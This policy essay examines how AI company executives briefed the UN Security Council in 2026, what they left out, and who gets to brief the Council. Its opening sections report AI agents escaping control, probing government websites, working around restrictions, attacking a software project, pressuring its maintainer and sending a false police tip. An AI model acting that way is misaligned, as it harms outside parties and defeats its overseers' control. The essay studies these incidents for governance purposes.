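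The public learned of the pause at the end of that week. On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. The pause came "just hours after" that disclosure, according to an Associated Press story that KQED published as *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The reporter may have confused the announcement of the pause with the decision to pause. If OpenAI did make the decision on Friday, Altman could have reported an escape to the Council on Wednesday, but the company-wide pause had not yet been decided.

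OpenAI had good reasons to withhold details three days after an escape. It was still investigating, and a public description could have helped someone exploit the same gap. Those reasons did not apply to the pause in training itself, which OpenAI disclosed within days. Mentioning the pause would also have helped Altman's argument. Companies lose money when they stop training, so a pause is much better evidence of real worry than a speech about losing control. Members could have asked him what had gone wrong and what he would need to see before restarting.

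Late detection was also becoming a weaker excuse for OpenAI by then. In August it had announced new monitoring and disclosed an earlier two-week pause (Fortune, 2026). The system was meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. If they couldn't confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they had to stop the run. A company with such a system should learn of a new incident within hours, although it may still need weeks to understand it and search older records.

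The disclosures continued after the Council meeting. On 2 October OpenAI revealed a hack of another Australian agency (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026). Three weeks later it said it would stop letting frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026). A diplomat relying on what was public on 23 September would have underestimated both the number of incidents and how much OpenAI thought it had to change.

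### When a government knew first

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, knew the results of its July test before the public did. It ran the test with internet access on and some of the model's safeguards off, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and pressured its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted and published its analysis in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Some of its findings may have come out sooner. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* links to a story about 19 attempted attacks by Anthropic and OpenAI models that the institute had found, but the headline alone doesn't establish whether the July case was among them.

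Part of the delay was for research. The institute replayed the scenario to find out why the model had behaved as it did, and learned that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. That finding was useful, but the foreign secretary of Britain, a permanent member of the Council, asked there for more transparency from AI companies while his own government's institute was still preparing its report.

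So knowledge differs among governments as well as between governments and companies. A few governments with technical institutes, or with the leading developers on their territory, know much more than the rest. A public briefing ought to matter most to the others, such as Liberia and Somalia, which have no comparable institute.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic already knew about the incidents in its 9 October report when Amodei spoke in September. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, a small Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia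 police website. Police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it, according to *Fortune* and *The Business Times* (October 2026). That delay would have ended in September, so Anthropic may have learned of the false tip shortly before or after Amodei spoke.

### Cryptography: one government hears first

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages, payments and passwords secret, and lets computers verify who they are communicating with. The companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

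In the public version, the companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics and is designed to resist quantum computers. They promised to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. The move is expensive, so the promise is a fairly credible sign that they took the findings seriously. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) read the statement as strong evidence that no collapse of encryption was imminent.

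A government that hears such news in private can learn much more. Its mathematicians can check the affected algorithm and the argument line by line. It can ask further questions over several weeks. It can find out which of its systems are exposed and start repairing them before criminals know where to look. A public meeting of the Security Council offers none of this, because anything a briefer says there also reaches attackers.

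A closed meeting wouldn't solve this either. The Council's private dialogues include all fifteen members, among them the United States, China and Russia, which spy on one another. An executive who described a usable attack there would be giving it to several intelligence services at once. Some knowledge about AI is therefore unsuitable for the Council in any format, and sharing it privately with people who can fix the problem is normal practice in computer security.

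Private disclosure has its own drawbacks for everyone who isn't told, because the government that hears first may want to use a weakness as well as repair it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) both protects American secrets and collects foreign ones. It once exploited a flaw in Windows for years before telling Microsoft, and in 2017 attackers used a stolen version of its tool to disrupt British hospitals. In this case, the agency urged people to switch to safer standards, which is some evidence that it wasn't trying to keep the weaknesses for itself.

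Other governments also depend on how well the first government explains itself. On 2 December the NSA and two other US bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA referred to "a significant threat", and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before officials and the companies coordinated their statements.

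Britain got better information than most countries. The US government briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). This gave the public some independent support for the companies' claims. A country without a similar relationship with the US had to take the advice on trust. It could still move to the new standards, but it would have had trouble deciding which systems to upgrade first, or how much else to postpone to pay for the work.

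The companies also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, saying only that they came "in recent months". Outsiders therefore can't check how prompt the notice to Washington was, or whether Altman and Amodei knew of any weakness when they briefed the Council. The December disclosure resembles the secure channels that Altman proposed at that meeting, but involved only one government.

### What the briefers stood to gain or lose

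OpenAI and Anthropic were both heading towards stock market listings that autumn, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This gave their executives a stake beyond the general interest any AI company has in AI rules. Investors like to hear that a model is extraordinarily capable, and they dislike lawsuits and unplanned pauses. An executive preparing to sell shares therefore has a reason to talk about the power of future AI and to say less about what the company's own agents did in June.

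Anthropic said in an October securities filing that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. These figures are directly relevant to the Council's worry that AI could speed up its own development. The full September figure didn't exist on the 23rd, but the company could have given one for an earlier month. Investors also have more legal protection than diplomats, because people who buy newly registered shares in the United States can sue if the company left important facts out of its registration statement.

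The day before the meeting, ABC News reported that the chipmaker Nvidia was in a deal to acquire Hugging Face. Every organisation that runs its own copy of an open model needs chips, so Delangue's call for more open-source AI suited Nvidia as well as Hugging Face. He had built his business on open models long before the deal, so the sale probably didn't create his opinion, but it did raise the amount of money that depended on it.

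Some people who want much tougher rules than the companies do still believe the executives mean what they say. One is Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction from AI. He attended meetings around the General Assembly that week and told Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026) that there were reasons for cynicism, but that he thought the chief executives sincerely feared losing control of the technology. His view carries some weight because he gains nothing from flattering them, but executives can sincerely fear the future and still be cautious about discussing last month's incident.

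The companies' lawyers had grounds for such caution. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had opened an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on incidents and safeguards. Courts can generally admit a chief executive's public statements as evidence against his company, so an admission to the Security Council could have been used in a lawsuit, while omitting it carried no penalty.

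The companies faced real legal risk. Australia set up a taskforce on the Medicare breach and planned AI safety legislation for 2027. By October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable.

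## Who has briefed the Council on AI and who has not

Nine people from outside the UN Secretariat briefed the Security Council at its four formal meetings on AI between July 2023 and September 2026. Six ran or worked for an AI company at the time. Eight worked in the United States or Canada, and none worked in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

These figures cover formal Council meetings where AI was the announced subject, and include every briefer except UN staff, such as the Secretary-General. Bengio spoke in 2026 as co-chair of the UN scientific panel on AI, but that briefing counts because the panel's members aren't UN staff. He briefed twice, so the nine people made ten appearances.

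| Meeting | Briefer | Main post | Country of work | Field | Company ties, declared or public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | Jack Clark | Anthropic | United States | Policy, formerly journalism | Co-founder |
| July 2023 | Yi Zeng | Chinese Academy of Sciences | China | AI and AI ethics | None known |
| December 2024 | Yann LeCun | Meta | United States | AI research | Chief AI scientist |
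| December 2024 | Fei-Fei Li | Stanford University, on leave | United States | Computer vision | Chief executive of World Labs |
| September 2025 | Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal | Canada | AI research | Co-founded Element AI, since sold |
| September 2025 | Yejin Choi | Stanford University | United States | Language and common sense in AI | Research with Nvidia |
| September 2026 | Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal | Canada | AI research | As in 2025 |
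| September 2026 | Sam Altman | OpenAI | United States | Business and investment | Chief executive |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei | Anthropic | United States | AI research | Chief executive and co-founder |
| September 2026 | Clément Delangue | Hugging Face | United States | Business | Chief executive and co-founder; sale to Nvidia agreed |

Places on these panels are scarce because the Council rarely meets on AI. Its first formal meeting on the subject was its 9,381st. The one in September 2026 was its 10,228th, according to 红星新闻's *联合国安理会将讨论AI安全问题，中美AI巨头公司受邀出席* (2026). Four of the 848 formal meetings in that span were about AI.

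### What the tally shows

The Council has relied on people from companies more than other UN bodies have. They made six of the ten appearances before the Council. By comparison, at least five of the 39 members of the UN's High-level Advisory Body worked for technology companies, and eight of the 40 members of the scientific panel have a current company role. Much of the gap comes from the September 2026 meeting, before which people from companies had made three of the six appearances.

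Three academics, Zeng, Choi and Bengio, made the other four appearances. All three work on AI itself, as does Li. Nobody on the list specialises in international law, war, labour or human rights. The United Nations' summary of the December 2024 meeting is titled *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, but neither outside briefer that day was an expert on war.

No trade union, human rights group, humanitarian organisation or group of people harmed by AI has briefed at these meetings. LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, could count as civil society, though it is a research laboratory. In 2019, civil society received about one in six of the Council's rule 39 invitations across all subjects.

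Zeng is the only briefer from China, and he worked for a state academy, so the Council has never heard from a Chinese developer at a formal meeting on AI. China's ambassador speaks at every such meeting, but he presents government policy and can't be expected to know how a Chinese developer tests its models.

Africa, Latin America and South Asia have about half the world's people but no briefer on the list. Their governments have spoken as Council members and in the 2025 open debate, where Algeria warned against Africa becoming a "lab rat" for new technology, according to the Stimson Center. Those governments could have done more to close the gap. Guyana, Sierra Leone, Algeria, Pakistan and Somalia each held the Council presidency between 2024 and 2026, and none called a formal meeting on AI. Liberia, which asked for faster action in September, has the presidency in December 2026.

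Counting by birthplace would make the list look more international, because of the nine, only Altman and Amodei were born in the United States and three were born in France. But it would not add anyone from the three missing regions.

### Less formal meetings, and meetings on technology in general

Council members have also discussed AI in Arria-formula meetings, which don't need the whole Council's agreement. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists one organised by Albania and the United Arab Emirates in December 2023, on disinformation and hate speech, and one organised by Greece, France and South Korea on 4 April 2025. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, the three briefers at the second meeting were a Greek government official, a researcher from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and a Secretariat adviser. None came from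 a company, a university or a campaign group. The narrow choice was the organisers' own, since they could have invited almost anyone.

The informal interactive dialogue of 2 September 2026 adds no names to the tally because it has no public record, and the Center on International Cooperation mentions it without saying who spoke.

Meetings on technology in general have had more varied speakers. In May 2022 the Council heard Nanjala Nyabola, a Kenyan writer on digital rights, and Dirk Druet, a researcher on peacekeeping, at a meeting that the United Nations' *Technology and security* describes as including civil society and academia. In October 2024 Switzerland invited four people to a meeting on scientific developments, according to the UN Security Council's record. They included Robin Geiss, an international lawyer who heads UNIDIR, and the president of DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on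 the governance of armies and police forces. Presidencies can therefore find lawyers and security specialists, but for meetings on AI itself they have mostly turned to people who build it.

### Degrees of independence

The other two speakers at the Swiss meeting were the neuroscientists Jocelyne Bloch and Grégoire Courtine. The record lists only their university posts, but they had also co-founded Onward Medical, which develops devices to help paralysed people move. Founding a company is a normal way to get an invention to patients and doesn't make their science less reliable, but diplomats can tell little from a university post about what a speaker might gain.

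Many AI professors also have financial ties to technology companies. In a 2021 study of computer science professors at four leading North American universities, including Stanford, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. Even Bengio, who has been the most critical of the companies, co-founded Element AI, a Montreal firm that the software company ServiceNow agreed to buy in 2020.

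Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, has a financial tie to six of the nine briefers or their organisations. It invested in Li's start-up, Choi did research with it, and ABC News reported its deal to acquire Hugging Face. In late 2025 Nvidia announced plans to invest billions of dollars in Altman's company, OpenAI, and in Anthropic, which Clark and Amodei co-founded. A diplomat who hears several of these six people recommend more spending on computing should not treat them as fully independent sources. The ties don't mean that Nvidia decides what they say, however, and the six disagree about a lot.

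Speakers from governments and non-profits have interests too. A scientist at a state academy may find it hard to contradict the state, and a charity has to keep its donors. UNIDIR runs its main forum on AI and security in partnership with Microsoft, as its researcher told the Arria meeting in April 2025. She deserves credit for disclosing this, although she presented it as an achievement rather than a possible conflict of interest.

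Comparing a speaker's interests with their advice is therefore more useful than classifying speakers as independent or biased. Choi's work with Nvidia matters a little when she asks for shared computing centres, but hardly at all when she says that models work badly in many languages.

### The argument over balance

In August 2023, Ian Bremmer, who runs a political risk consultancy, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that governments can't govern AI without including technology companies. Their reason was that these companies already hold a kind of sovereignty over the digital world. Suleyman was running an AI company at the time and stood to benefit from this advice. UNIDIR's researcher made a milder version of the argument at the Arria meeting, saying that a wealth of critical expertise lay outside governments.

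The argument is strong for unreleased models and for companies' internal records, which outsiders usually can't see. It is weaker for models that anyone can use and test. It also doesn't show that the expert has to be an employee. METR and Redwood Research wrote the best early account of the attack on Hugging Face after OpenAI gave them access to its records. This suggests that a government mainly needs access, and a chief executive's speech provides little.

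Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues argued the opposite in a public statement in March 2023, saying that the people most affected by AI should have a say, including gig workers, artists whose work companies had used, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. Two months earlier, *TIME* had reported that a contractor for OpenAI paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and abuse. One of Gebru's co-authors, Margaret Mitchell, worked for Hugging Face, so people inside companies can hold this view too.

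Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center argues that if people in rich countries write most of the rules, the rules may not meet the needs of poorer countries, which could import digital weaknesses faster than they gain useful technology. Before the 2025 debate, her colleague Giulia Neaher told diplomats that they had to consider how AI's uses differ in regions with little influence over technology or international rules.

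Company speakers may also narrow the agenda. The experts Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 mentioned agenda-setting more often than any other way AI companies influence policy. The September 2026 meeting gives this worry some support. That day, The Jerusalem Post quoted an anonymous European diplomat as saying the key question was whether "algorithms interacting with each other" could trigger a war. News accounts of the four briefings do not mention that question.

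Other researchers had studied the diplomat's question. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of simulated countries and found that all five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. A simulation is weak evidence about real armies, but one of these researchers could have addressed the question directly. Two months after the meeting, Guterres told the Council that wars had become "proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting", Xinhua reported. No civilian who has lived under such targeting or lawyer who has investigated it has briefed at a formal meeting on AI.

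Some of this expertise reaches other parts of the UN. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that states and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva in June 2026 to discuss military AI, the first such gathering under UN auspices. Defenders of the Council's choices could say that it doesn't need to repeat that discussion, and that a wider panel may produce a vaguer meeting. The Stimson Center found that states raised such a wide range of threats in the 2025 debate that the Council needed to narrow its focus.

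Lawyers and specialists in conflict have the strongest claim to brief the Council, because its job is peace and security. Labour experts have a weaker claim, since the UN has a separate agency for labour. But companies also need the platform less than most other speakers do. ABC News reported, for example, that Altman was expected at a White House state dinner for President Xi the day after his briefing, along with the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

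### What the Center on International Cooperation found

*Aware but Unwired* appeared on 9 September 2026, two weeks before the three chief executives spoke. The Center on International Cooperation acknowledges in it that the Council had debated AI repeatedly and heard from prominent people in business and academia. It still found five gaps, beginning with the lack of structured access to technical expertise. The other four are that:

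- the Council does not consistently consider AI in its work on particular countries;
- its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible when AI causes harm;
- it has not worked out when AI amounts to a threat to peace under Article 39 of the Charter, the finding it needs before it can impose sanctions or authorise force;
- it lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as monitoring sanctions.

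AI companies could help most with the first gap on the Center's list, and with the third when they hold the records of an attack. Filling the others requires people who know the law, the conflicts or the UN. Adding more famous technologists to a yearly meeting would not fill most of the gaps.

The Council has heard from some of the best AI scientists in the world, but it has had no structured access to them. They came only when a presidency chose to invite them, and usually spoke for 15 minutes. Between briefings, a member that wanted to know whether a new model was dangerous had nobody to ask on the Council's behalf.

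### Regular meetings and standing sources of advice

The Center recommends recurring briefings, which would be the smallest change. UNIDIR proposed a yearly Council session on the state of AI in April 2025, and Slovenia suggested regular briefings that September. The Council already holds an annual debate on women, peace and security. A yearly session on AI would take perhaps half a day and let members bring a briefer back to ask how last year's forecasts had turned out.

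The main obstacle is that one presidency can't commit the next, and some permanent members don't want the Council to do more on AI. Russia says further Council work on AI would duplicate work done elsewhere. In response, supporters can cite the Swiss presidential statement on science and technology of October 2024, which appears in Security Council Report's *UN Documents for Technologies*. The Council issues such statements only when no member objects, so Russia and the United States both accepted it.

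Security Council Report (2026) recommended an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, and Global Issues reported that a new Council group on that subject first met on 18 November 2026. Council members have run a similar group on climate and security since 2020. It continued after Russia vetoed a resolution on the subject in 2021, which suggests that informality protects such groups, though it also means they can't make decisions. If the new group meets in private, companies may tell it more than they would say in public, but outsiders won't be able to check what they said.

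The UN scientific panel on AI can give all fifteen Council members the same written evidence, and donors already pay for it. There is precedent for a scientific body briefing the Council, as the World Meteorological Organization first did in January 2019. But the panel reviews existing research and has no right to inspect companies, and its mandate excludes military AI. UNIDIR could fill part of that gap through its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which had been running for about six months by November (UNIDIR, 2026).

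Government testing institutes have better access to the models, but they are expensive, and only a few countries have one that developers give access to models before release. The institutes' agreements with companies may limit what they can say, and Russia or China might not believe a British institute's finding about an American model.

The Council has reason to be careful with technical evidence from a single government. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented intelligence on Iraqi weapons to the Council, and much of it turned out to be wrong. A month later Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told members that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The Council learned this because the agency had its own inspectors. There is no such agency for AI, but several governments' institutes formed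 a network in November 2024 and have tested models together. A joint finding from the network would be more credible than a national one. Kenya's membership would add to that credibility, but China is not a member.

### Changing how briefers are chosen and questioned

A presidency could pair each company speaker with someone who has a different interest in the same question. Each extra speaker would take about 15 minutes. France came close in September 2026, when it invited both OpenAI and the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked, but the two chief executives had no set time to answer each other. Economic theory suggests that having a chance to reply matters as much as having a second speaker.

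Choosing the second speaker is difficult. A presidency that has built a meeting around a theme has little reason to invite someone who will dispute it, and other members may disagree over whom to invite. Pairing speakers can also make a fringe view look respectable, as happened when broadcasters paired climate scientists with people who denied the evidence. Choosing speakers with opposing interests would work better than searching for someone willing to disagree.

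Written questions would take less effort and would probably be more useful. The US Senate sends them to witnesses after hearings. The expert panels that monitor the Council's sanctions also write to companies, and can note in their reports which ones failed to reply. Diplomats would need a few days to draft good questions and check the answers, and the company could refuse to respond or have its lawyers write an answer with no substance.

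Any Council member could write to a briefer with questions, without needing the other members to agree on them, and ask the UN to publish the exchange as a Council document. Woodward used the same route for Britain's concept note in 2023. If one company listed the incidents it knew about and another refused, members would learn something from the refusal.

Publishing declarations of interest would cost almost nothing, and the European Medicines Agency already does it for its experts. But disclosure can make advice more biased. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A declaration is therefore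 most useful when members can also question the speaker.

Declarations carry another risk at the Council, which often hears activists from repressive countries. An activist who had to publish a list of foreign donors could be prosecuted at home. The Council could reduce this risk by asking only about commercial interests in the subject of the meeting and by letting the presidency withhold details that would endanger a speaker.
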